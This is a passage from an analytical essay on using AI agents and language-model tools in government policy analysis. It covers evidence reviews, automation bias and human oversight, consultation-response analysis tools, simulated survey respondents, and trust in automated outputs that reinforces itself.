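Defenders of automation can reply that the existing evidence was never balanced. The APE project starts from the observation that most policies, "probably millions of them globally", never receive a rigorous evaluation. When an evaluation costs almost nothing, someone can study a change in a county's bus fares, which would never justify a year of a professor's time.

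Human researchers also follow data and fashion. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* found that outside applied microeconomics, difference-in-differences accounts for the overwhelming majority of the growth in experimental and quasi-experimental methods. Human researchers were therefore moving in the same direction as the agents.

Researchers and journals have long preferred striking results, a bias that automated projects could correct. APE publishes its failures along with its papers. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents did not hide inconvenient results and readily replaced marketable claims with negative ones.

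That last habit causes problems in policy work. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that nothing could work after trying a few approaches without success. An agent that evaluates a small job-training scheme with too little data may likewise report no effect when the scheme does help. If a minister reads that as proof of failure, the scheme may be worse off than if nobody had evaluated it.

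The comparison with human fashion also leaves out that researchers who find no data can run a survey, organise a randomised trial, or persuade a company to share its records, which APE's agents do not do. If researchers do these things less often because public data have become so easy to analyse, both their choices and the agents' will skew which questions get studied.

The reply is strong for policies that have public data but no evaluation, where even a mediocre study may be better than nothing if readers know its limits. It is weaker for heavily studied subjects, where Zampa's results suggest that agents do their best work but where another paper adds least. The benefit therefore depends largely on who picks the questions. A ministry could list its unevaluated programmes and have agents work through them, recording which ones they could not study and why. According to Big Muddy Blog,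 Project APE already publishes the results of its idea generation, so an outsider could count how many ideas the agents abandoned for lack of data.

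## What human analysts add, and what their review catches

Even if an agent carries out the studies, people in the ministry still have to decide what the studies are for and whether to believe them. Human work on policy evidence falls into three roles. Framing means choosing the question and deciding what counts as success. Analysis means finding the studies, preparing the data, choosing methods and drawing conclusions. Review means judging finished work that someone or something else produced.

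Framing a study of phone bans involves deciding whether test scores matter more than bullying, sleep or teachers' time. A ban could succeed on one of these and fail on another, and data can't determine which matters most. Automation mostly takes over analysis, so people spend more of their time on framing and review. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a British official describes the analyst's job as moving from producing content towards designing systems and verifying their outputs.

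### What a reviewer no longer knows

An analyst who did the work knows which options she dropped and why. If a gain in test scores disappeared when she left out one unusual year, she knows the result is fragile, even if the final draft doesn't mention it. A reviewer who receives only the draft has no reason to ask about that year. Expert reviewers in the immigration experiments described earlier approved analyses that reached opposite conclusions, because each one looked reasonable by itself.

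Doing the analysis also makes people familiar with the data. Someone who has read 500 school phone policies has probably noticed that many of the "bans" let pupils keep a phone in their pocket. A reviewer who sees only a column of ones and zeros headed "ban" can't tell this.

The third loss is skill, which takes practice to maintain. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the problem in automated industrial plants in 1983. Operators who only monitor a machine get little practice at running the process, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens and the work is hardest. The same could happen to policy analysts, though there is little direct evidence. Experienced analysts may keep their judgement for years after they stop writing code. New recruits are a bigger worry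 because they may start as reviewers and never acquire the skill.

### A British trial of evidence reviews

In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, tested AI assistance with two British government departments. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on the effects of the spread of new technology on growth and productivity in the UK. Both had been at the company for about two years and worked from the same brief. One used no AI tools. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help with the writing.

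| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 | −30% |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

The AI-assisted review was 36 hours ahead before revisions, but it lost almost nine of those hours in revisions because the departments judged its first draft weaker. Senior reviewers found the draft repetitive and said it tended to present each study in isolation, while the human-only draft had more "connective tissue" between the studies. The unassisted researcher also selected studies faster, which Egan and colleagues attribute to having engaged more deeply with the papers while searching. This fits the idea that slow reading gives an analyst knowledge that is useful later.

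The tools made mistakes that a reader of the finished review would have struggled to find. Claude reported that one study did not cover the UK, but according to a footnote, it did. The researcher found the mistake by opening the paper. If the researcher had trusted the answer, a relevant study could have been left out of the review with no sign of the omission. Claude also made errors when combining many summaries into one account, and did better with one paper at a time.

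The final versions of the two reviews were of similar quality. Each had three conclusions, two of which were on similar themes. But the reviews cited 20 and 22 studies, with only four in common. The AI-assisted review cited more studies focused on the UK (11 against 4) and more from before 2010 (8 against 1). Neither list was clearly better, and a minister who received only one review would not have known how different its evidence could have been.

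The trial had one researcher on each side and covered one topic, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from differences between the two people. The reviewers also knew which draft was which. Several said that the human draft "comes from a rational place", meaning that its author could explain every decision, and this may have made them harsher on the other draft. Egan and colleagues treat the trial as a case study and do not generalise from it.

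### Briefing notes and later tests

Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2024) dealt better with reviewers' expectations. The researchers prepared three kinds of briefing note: machine-written, human-written, and machine-written with human editing. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded the notes, and the researchers told only one panel that a machine had been involved. The panels judged that the machine could not write useful briefings by itself, though its notes might supplement an analyst's work. The technology was old, however. The article is based on Safaei's master's thesis, whose record lists GPT-2, a model from 2019, among its keywords.

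Newer tests also find the tools more useful for some tasks than others. Avis (2026) tried chatbots, research assistants and systematic review tools across 19 outputs of K4DD, a British programme that supplies rapid evidence on development and diplomacy. The tools were promising in the early stages of research but of limited use on complex questions. The Innovation and Research Caucus, in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), advised Britain's research funder that language models summarise large documents reliably but are much less reliable at synthesising evidence. Reviewers in the 2024 trial noticed something similar.

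Making recommendations goes a step beyond synthesis and requires knowing who would have to carry them out. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on Chinese social security by human researchers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's were vaguer, relied on fewer policy instruments and would have been hard for local officials to implement. Egan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4 a 350-word brief and asked it to go straight to conclusions. They called the results sensible but "safe", and too general to act on.

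Models have improved much since most of these tests, and the agents that now reproduce whole papers would probably write better reviews and briefings than Claude 2 did. Better models also make review harder in one respect, because stilted prose made the reviewers of the 2024 draft suspicious, and a fluent draft with the same mistakes would give them less warning. NIHR HAPRU, a British health policy research unit, noted in November 2025 that some government and health bodies already used Elicit although its reliability was still unknown.

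### Do officials defer to machines?

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. If reviewers are prone to it, a human check on an automated analysis will catch fewer errors than the ministry expects.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The first experiment found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert, and neither did the second, with 904 people. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

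The second experiment did find that participants were more likely to follow advice predicting poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Civil servants did not show this pattern in the third experiment. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and the publicity may have made them more careful than officials usually are.

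These are good null results, but they apply to reviewers who have contrary evidence in front of them. Someone checking a finished evidence review usually has to find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. Together with the Dutch results, this suggests that the effort of disagreeing may matter more than any special respect for machines.

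Expertise seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy cases, the odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower in the West Point group, after adjusting for age, sex, performance in practice rounds and attitudes to AI. If the public followed wrong advice 30% of the time, the West Point group would follow it about 14% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly range from 19% to 81%. Beliefs about AI made no clear difference here, unlike in the labelling experiment.

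The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points the same way. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs. Where studies with experts and realistic tasks did find it, the evidence was much weaker. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact counts are doubtful, but the pattern does not depend on one study.)

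Professional analysts may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest. But none of these experiments tested whether analysts would notice a missing qualification on page 40 of a fluent report, which is different from resisting bad advice on an easy identification task.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws and guidelines allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. He writes mainly about tools that help officials decide individual cases, such as risk scores, but the argument also applies to a ministry that promises to have a person review every automated analysis. It can be set out in four premises:

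1. Governments rely on human oversight as a central safeguard when they adopt algorithms.
2. People are unable to perform the oversight that the rules expect of them.
3. A rule that assumes working oversight gives flawed tools an appearance of safety, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to justify or reject.
4. When a tool causes harm, the rule directs blame at the person who was supposed to catch the error and away from the agency and the vendor.

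The first premise rests on Green's survey of 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made by an algorithm alone, while others require that officials keep discretion or that human involvement be "meaningful". The premise is largely sound, although a written rule may be only one of several safeguards in practice.

The most relevant evidence concerns the second premise. Green cites research showing that people often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and doubts that training solves the problem. Two findings give some reason to doubt a strong version of the premise. Participants in the Dutch experiments showed no special deference to the algorithm, and in a case Green himself discusses, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's erroneous scores. But both groups had information about the case that did not come from the algorithm. The premise is more convincing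 when the reviewer sees only the machine's output, as often happens with a finished policy analysis.

The third premise concerns what agencies would do without the rule. A defender of oversight could reply that they might use the same tools with no review, and that a weak check is better than none. A survey of policy texts cannot show whether they would. The reply works best for tools already in wide informal use, such as chatbots for drafting briefs, because a ministry can't realistically stop their use by withholding approval. It works less well for a costly new system whose approval depends on the promise of human review.

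One objection to the fourth premise is that a named reviewer makes somebody answerable, which is better than blaming "the system". But the Deloitte case in Australia supports Green. The firm said that its staff had not followed the appropriate review processes, which put the fault in the review and left open whether its use of the tool was sound.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process. This would be slow for everyday analysis, and a ministry could not hold a public consultation each time an official wanted to summarise a report. The requirement for evidence is easier to apply. A ministry that claims a human checks everything should be able to report what share of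 errors its checkers find.

### Citations that prompt checking, and citations that replace it

Showing the source next to each claim can make review easier. In AVA, a research assistant built on more than 4,000 World Bank reports, a user who clicks on a citation sees the relevant page with the passage highlighted. AVA also declines to answer when it finds too little support in the reports. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied its use between May and August 2025, when fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini drafted and checked the answers. Several of the researchers work for the World Bank.

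In a trial of AVA, researchers offered immediate access to 2,212 people, chosen at random from those who had signed up, and made another 552 wait. In the final survey, people with access estimated that AI saved them about 0.6 to 0.8 fewer hours a week than the waiting group estimated, a difference within the margin of error. Only 11% of those with access and 22% of the waiting group completed that survey. Most of the waiting group also used other AI services, so the comparison is closer to AVA versus ChatGPT than to AI versus no AI.

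The paper's abstract emphasises that sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, but its table gives 1.8 to 3.3 hours, and neither estimate in the table is significant at the 5% level. The estimates compare people who returned to AVA with people who used it once, and these groups were not randomly assigned. In the same table, the time that returning users said they saved with AI fell over the study, but by less than it did for one-time users.

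In interviews with 20 users, 17 rated the citations five out of five for usefulness and the other three rated them four. They said the citations let them confirm a claim immediately instead of searching through a long report. This makes claims easier to verify, because checking a source takes seconds instead of minutes.

Yet the users mostly opened a source only when a claim was surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it can miss errors in claims that look ordinary. Suppose a briefing has 40 cited claims, four of them wrong, and a user checks the ten that look surprising. If the wrong claims are no more surprising than the rest, the user will find one of the four on average. Whether a claim looks surprising also depends on what the user already believes. An official who favours phone bans is unlikely to open the source for "phone bans raise test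 scores" and learn that the study covered a single district.

Some users seem to have found the mere presence of a citation reassuring. One said that seeing the source and its context "reassures you the model does not hallucinate". Another inferred from AVA's refusals that it "does not fabricate", although a system can decline some questions and still answer others wrongly. A policy analyst said that with World Bank material "I don't have to think that I haven't done enough research". A page-level citation cannot justify that confidence, because it lets readers check whether a report supports the claim but not whether research outside the World Bank contradicts it.

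Interviewees reported no mismatches between claims and sources. AVA may well be accurate, but people who check selectively would also miss some of the mismatches, so their reports are weak evidence of accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues warn that a trusted system can lead to automation bias, because users stop verifying when it is usually right. (A later section covers how checking declines over time.)

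AVA's users also asked many broad questions, such as how labour regulations should evolve after the pandemic. The researchers concluded that people wanted help framing complex questions and identifying possible directions. An official who reviews the answer carefully may still have relied on the tool to choose which options to consider.

### When review works

Automation can increase the time a reviewer needs. In the British trial, revisions took 30% of the total hours for the AI-assisted review and about 15% for the human-only one. A manager who cut review time because drafting was faster would have left too little time for those revisions. Better tools may make fewer errors, but someone still has to look for them. The strongest argument for citations like AVA's is that they make a draft easier to check.

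More time does little to help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Anyone can discover that a cited book doesn't exist, but it takes knowledge of schools to see that two kinds of phone ban should not share a category. The experiments with experts support this, with the limits already described. To have expert reviewers in ten years, a ministry will also have to let some analysts do whole analyses themselves, including some that a machine could do faster. Budget holders may be tempted to cut this work because it costs money now and its benefit is hard to measure.

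The reviewer also has to be able to reject the work. In the British trial, departments could send a weak draft back, and did. A junior official who receives an automated analysis an hour before the minister's announcement may have the same formal power but no practical way to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors, so it probably matters whether anyone will ask the reviewer to explain an approval.

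Reviewers who can see the intermediate steps recover part of what they lost by not doing the analysis themselves. Useful records include the rejected studies with reasons for each, the coded documents, and the statistical models that the agent tried and dropped. The researcher in the British trial could catch Claude's mistake about the UK because Claude gave a verdict on each paper, and the paper itself was at hand. However, such records can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer will read only a sample. Choosing some of that sample at random is better than checking only the parts that seem suspicious, because reviewers, like AVA's users, can miss errors that match what they expect.

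Reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed unless a journalist or an academic later discovers them. All participants in the West Point experiment received feedback in five practice rounds before the test, so the results do not show how much it helped. A ministry could give its reviewers feedback by planting known errors in drafts, counting how many they find, and removing the rest before publication. If they find 12 of 20, their detection rate is about 60%, with a plausible range from 36% to 81%. If they also found 30 real errors over the same period, they probably missed around 20 more. That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so the ministry would have to include missing qualifications and wrongly rejected studies as well as references to invented books.

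## Summarising or simulating the public's views

Some policy evidence comes from asking people, as when residents object to a road, claimants describe what losing a benefit would do to them, or parents explain why a diabetic child needs a phone in class. AI systems can now summarise what people have said, for example by sorting the responses to a public consultation. They can also answer in people's place, using simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a person of a given description would. Officials can check a summary against the original responses, which don't exist for a simulated answer.

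### How a consultation tool sorts responses

Analysts traditionally read a sample of responses, draw up a list of themes, then record which themes each remaining response mentions. Consult, a tool built by a team inside the British government, follows the same order, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Software reads every answer to a question and proposes themes. Officials add, edit or remove themes until they accept the list. A language model then assigns each answer to one or more approved themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs and lets officials read the original answers.

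Trials of such tools usually report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, as in the fact-checking tests described earlier. If a reviewer ticks themes A, B and C for an answer and the tool ticks A and B, the tool has found two-thirds of the reviewer's themes and added no others, so F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the scores over all answers.

| Consult trial (2025) | Tool against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
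|---|---|---|
| Scotland, cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| England and Wales, water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Britain, disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

The Scottish trial was Consult's first on a live consultation. Officials also read all of the more than 2,000 responses, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that they left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and that most of their changes involved a few themes. In the benefits trial, 125 people checked 87,738 answers for the Department for Work and Pensions. In the main phase, they left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of answers. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult more often missed a theme than assigned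 one wrongly. Its scores were nearly the same for respondents with a disability (0.819) and without one (0.815).

Analysing a consultation by the usual method can cost up to £100,000. Consult analysed the water review's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours on checks, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In a planning pilot in Greater Cambridge, another tool cut analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Reviewers in the benefits trial took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that pace, experts could check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours, but the water review had 73 questions and more than 50,000 responses. Consult is still being tested, and a wider roll-out is planned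 for 2027.

### Why agreement with reviewers can mislead

The benefits evaluation concludes that Consult's answers were closer to the reviewers' answers than the reviewers' were to each other's. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed what they disagreed with, and this shared starting point can itself make the tool look closer to both reviewers. For example, if two reviewers each independently change a fifth of the tool's answers, each matches the tool on 80% of answers, but they match each other on only about 64%.

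The two F1 scores also come from different phases of the trial, and policy experts gave feedback on the list of themes between the phases. The timing may matter a lot. On a separate set of campaign responses, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against reviewers in the first phase and 0.86 in the second. The evaluation does not explain the increase or name the language model behind the tool.

The government's announcement about the water review uses a weaker comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. A tool that copied one group's answers would score 100% on the first measure, however poor those answers were. The announcement also gives F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

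Britain's Department for Transport ran a better test on its own tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. In its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), people coded some answers without seeing the tool's output, and the tool scored 0.75. In live pilots, where people amended the tool's output, it scored 0.93. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. On the questions where the department could make the comparison, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it sorts ordinary answers competently.

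The department shows its users a confidence interval around each theme's frequency. The software calculates this interval by repeatedly resampling the coded answers, so it does not account for coding mistakes. Those require a correction based on human labels, like those described earlier.

### The objection that only one person makes

Suppose a council consults on a housing estate and receives 10,000 responses, mostly about traffic, rents and school places. A retired drainage engineer points out that the site plan omits a buried culvert and that the lowest homes will flood. The tool files her answer under "flooding and drainage" with 300 others, which is the correct theme, so the answer gets a perfect F1 score. The summary then lists flooding as a worry for some respondents but leaves out the one fact that could stop the scheme. Even if the tool had filed her answer under "parking", the average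 F1 score across all responses would have fallen by no more than 0.0001.

The usual tests are not designed to detect this. When the benefits evaluators compared how the tool and the reviewers ranked the themes, they left out every theme below 5% of answers, because small changes in a rare theme's count can move it many places. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200, as making a substantive point that no listed theme covered. The evaluators reasonably took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but it offers no such reassurance about rare points like the engineer's.

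Manual analysis can also miss her point. The Department for Transport suggests in its guidance that analysts build the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and a random sample of 200 from 10,000 would have only a 2% chance of including hers. A tired coder who reached her response later might just tick "flooding". The department's tool processes every response and has a separate step to find rare points of high policy relevance, which the department calls "golden insights". Officials in live pilots mostly accepted these, but they reviewed the tool's list alongside a random sample of responses, so they would have missed any point absent from both. In the department's blind test of main themes, the tool found 124 of the 165 that people had identified, and rare points are presumably harder to find.

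A summary can also leave out disagreement. Canada's innovation ministry used four language models to sort 64,600 answers about its AI strategy, and AI also helped to analyse 32 papers by its expert advisers. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argues that the ministry's report softened the experts' advice. For example, several had criticised slow procurement and delayed funding decisions, but the report presented balanced priorities with few trade-offs. Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the papers, so he was partly comparing one AI summary with another. But the ministry published the experts' papers, so anyone can check his claim by reading them.

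The ministry did not do the same with the public's answers. It reports a success rate of at least 90% in categorising them without explaining how it defined success, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. It also states in its report that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting AI talent, but not how many of them did, so outsiders cannot check whether the summary is accurate.

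### When machines write the submissions

Campaigns inflated response counts in consultations long before language models. The water review received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through four campaigns, according to figures from the Independent Water Commission (2025). The Commission could separate the campaign responses because they arrived by known routes. One campaign's 970 responses followed a single template, so the Commission described them separately instead of adding them to the totals for each question.

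A language model can remove that clue by wording every submission differently. Suppose 1,000 residents respond to a road scheme, 600 in favour and 400 against, and one opponent generates another 1,000 distinct objections under invented names. The share of submissions in favour falls from 60% to 30%. A safety problem mentioned by 60 residents now appears in 3% of submissions instead of 6%, which puts it below the cut-off in the benefits trial. A consultation tool could sort all 2,000 submissions perfectly and still misrepresent the residents' views.

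Screening out text that looks machine-written would exclude people who use AI to express their own views, such as a resident with little English who writes her objection with a chatbot. The researcher Chris Schmitz, quoted in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, proposes limiting each citizen to one statement. This would reduce the volume of submissions, whether people or AI wrote them, but it requires identity checks, which could deter a benefit claimant who fears reprisals. Schmitz also says that a British tool already uses AI to help people object to planning applications. It is unclear how many submissions such tools produce.

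Officials can also give the counts less weight. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so even unmanipulated totals do not show what share of the public holds a view. For this reason, the transport department's guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. A ministry that follows it gives campaigners less reason to flood a consultation with responses, although a flood would still make the engineer's letter harder to find.

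### When a model answers for people

Argyle and colleagues set the pattern for simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the background details of real participants in American election surveys, such as age, race, party and ideology, into short first-person descriptions. They then had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue each description with an answer, such as whom the person had voted for, and compared the results with the real participants' answers. The match was often close. But American politics was a favourable subject, because party and ideology predict most American votes and the model's training data included a lot of text about it.

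Later work suggests that how closely simulated answers match real ones depends on what is compared. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds language models well suited to simulating averages, norms and the effects of experimental treatments, but less suited to simulating the behaviour of specific groups, especially marginalised ones. Studies cited in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) report that simulations exaggerated effects, got the spread of answers wrong, and understated differences within groups.

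An official who sees only the average would miss these faults. If parents rate a phone ban at 3 out of 5 on average, most may be lukewarm, or half may be delighted and half furious, in which case protests are likely. A simulation that gives every parent a moderate answer would match the average in both cases but miss the anger in the second.

Bin Tareaf tested 12 openly available models in economic games for which good human data exist. In one game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pool. Eight of 11 models made first-round payments close to those of people, but no model matched how people behaved by the end. In another game, changing the order of two listed options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

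Bin Tareaf also changed familiar games so that the published answer was no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points and the other can reject it, which normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder would score more by refusing any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models moved its minimum acceptable offer to the right level, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. This matters for policy because ministries often ask about proposals that nobody has yet seen or written about. However, games are not opinion surveys, and all 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The model that adapted was the only one trained to reason, so the strongest current systems may well do better.

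An analyst can also tune a simulation until it gives the desired answer. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The results showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, depending on the model, the wording and the handling of extreme values. She proposes that researchers preregister such experiments and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand.

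### Simulating what a policy would do to people

Barnett and colleagues use models to compare policies before anyone adopts them. They began with short stories about harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public suggested remedies, 31 of them for manipulation, which gives just over two billion possible packages. For each package it tries, the method has a language model rewrite the stories as if those remedies were in force. A model adjusted to match the public's earlier ratings then scores how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. The package's total is

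score = α × (reduction in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

where the user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public rated their support for each remedy. A search program keeps the best packages, combines and varies them, and repeats.

The method measures perceived harm, which Barnett and colleagues distinguish from actual harm. A model asked to describe a world with a policy in force will tend to write a story in which the policy works. It might well describe attentive pupils and rising marks after a school phone ban, whereas Allcott and colleagues found an average effect on scores close to zero. The method discards implausible stories, but did so in fewer than 0.1% of cases. It is useful for choosing which packages deserve a proper evaluation. Its designers present it this way and add that simulations should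 never replace decision-makers.

### Piloting a survey, and a group no survey reaches

Simulated respondents can help pilot a survey. If half of them misread a question about "restrictions" on phones, the wording probably needs revising. They can also suggest answer options that the designers forgot. A mistake at this stage does limited damage, because real people will answer the final version and their answers can reveal the mistake.

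Simulated respondents' answers are not evidence of public opinion, because they do not depend on what people currently think. If a scandal turned parents against school phone pouches next week, a survey the week after would record the change, but a model trained last year would answer as before. Giving the model the latest news would help a little, but it would then be inferring parents' views from press coverage.

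Pollsters already use statistical models to estimate opinion in towns where they interviewed hardly anyone, and defenders of simulated opinion can cite this as a precedent. Those models work from recent answers by real people elsewhere, and pollsters can test them against new answers. A language model could likewise contribute to a sound estimate if researchers used a fresh human sample to measure and correct its errors, and the estimate would be evidence because of that sample.

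The defence of simulation is stronger where researchers cannot survey the people concerned. Suppose a ministry is considering whether to let live-in domestic workers without legal status report abusive employers without risking deportation. No list of these workers exists, their employers answer the door, and they have good reason to avoid officials. The ministry will decide anyway, and without a simulation it would rely on the guesses of civil servants who may never have met such a worker. A simulation that draws on court records and charity reports might be more accurate.

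A simulation might predict these workers' answers correctly, but nobody could check, because there are no real answers to compare with them. The circumstances that keep the workers out of surveys also keep them from writing much, so the model has learned mostly from what other people write about them. If it predicted that 85% would come forward, the ministry might expect thousands of reports and receive a handful, because the workers do not believe the promise. A precise figure would also make further evidence seem unnecessary, which would weaken the case for paying a community group to find 20 workers and talk to them. The simulation is more useful as a list of possible fears for that group to ask about.

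### A correct prediction is not a hearing

Even if a future model could predict every person's answer perfectly, a ministry that used it in place of a consultation would deny people the chance to be heard. They could not offer reasons the ministry had not thought to ask about, change their minds after hearing the other side, or complain that the ministry had ignored their submissions.

People who take part can also reject the terms of the question. The water review asked respondents to choose their most important outcome from a list that did not include public ownership. Nationalisation was the most common theme, at 19%, among the 361 answers from people who chose "other" and explained their choice. After its consultation on cosmetic procedures, the Scottish Government published revised proposals in *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Respondents can compare these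 with the original proposals and judge whether the government took their views into account.

A consultation gives people who oppose a scheme the opportunity to argue with those deciding on it, which neither a simulation nor an opinion poll does. Consultations may mostly attract organised or angry people, so an accurate simulation might better represent the opinions of the majority who don't respond, but so would a good poll. A ministry that needs to know how common a view is can run a poll alongside the consultation.

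Machine summaries raise a milder version of the same worry, because people may not feel heard if only a model has read their submissions. In 2023 research for the Department for Transport, participants were generally comfortable with AI analysis, partly because people would still write the final response. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* goes further, calling for links from each summary back to the original evidence and a right for the people represented in a summary to contest it. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that already lets people correct summaries in live meetings. It transcribes small-group discussions and produces an analysis while the participants are still in the room, so they can correct its account of what they said.

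## How trust in automated outputs can reinforce itself

Trust in an automated system reinforces itself when it grows because people rely on the system, without anyone having tested its accuracy. For example, officials who have used a consultation tool for a year without a complaint will probably trust it more than they did at the start. That trust is justified if they compared a sample of the tool's output with the original responses. Otherwise, the year without complaints is evidence only that they used the tool.

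Trust in automated outputs can reinforce itself in at least four ways. People who trust a system check it less, so they find fewer of its errors. Its outputs enter the literature, where later writers mistake them for independent sources. Models used to review other models' work may approve it too easily. And when officials act on a prediction, their actions can determine which data they collect next. For trust to reinforce itself, reliance must distort the evidence about a system's accuracy, and the distorted evidence must then increase reliance. Researchers have mostly studied the first step.

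### Fewer checks, fewer errors found

Suppose a ministry's automated briefings contain 1,000 factual claims a year, 40 of them wrong. Reviewers check a random sample against the sources and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. The table shows the average results for checking half of the claims and for checking a tenth.

| Claims checked | Wrong claims in the sample | Errors found | Errors that remain | Errors found per claim checked |
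|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 4 | about 3 | about 37 | 3.2% |

The number of errors found falls fivefold and more errors reach the minister, although the system is as accurate as before. A manager who watches only the number of errors found will think the system has improved, and may cut checking again.

The share in the last column is a better measure. In a random sample it averages 3.2% however many claims the reviewers check, and dividing it by the detection rate of 80% gives the true error rate of 4%. But small samples make it unreliable. Three errors in 100 claims are compatible with a share between about 1% and 8.5%, and reviewers who checked only 20 claims would find no errors in about half of years. The share also misleads if reviewers become less attentive after a long run of correct claims. If their detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the share would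 halve to 1.6% even though the system had not changed.

The arithmetic is certain, but there is only moderate evidence that offices behave this way. Users of the World Bank's research assistant AVA mostly opened a source when a claim surprised them, and experiments on automation bias have mixed results. To observe the whole loop, a researcher would need several years of records from an office that checked less because earlier checks had found little. The experiments described earlier were too short for that.

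Academic publishing provides some evidence of the opposite pattern, in which more checking turned up more errors. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature*, interviewed Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy. In January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fake references. She found the fake references through checks she had not made before 2025. Without those checks, an editor might have reported no problem with the same submissions.

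### Outputs that return as sources

An invented reference does more damage if someone cites it again, because readers then see two documents that seem to agree. This can happen more often when more invented references are in circulation.

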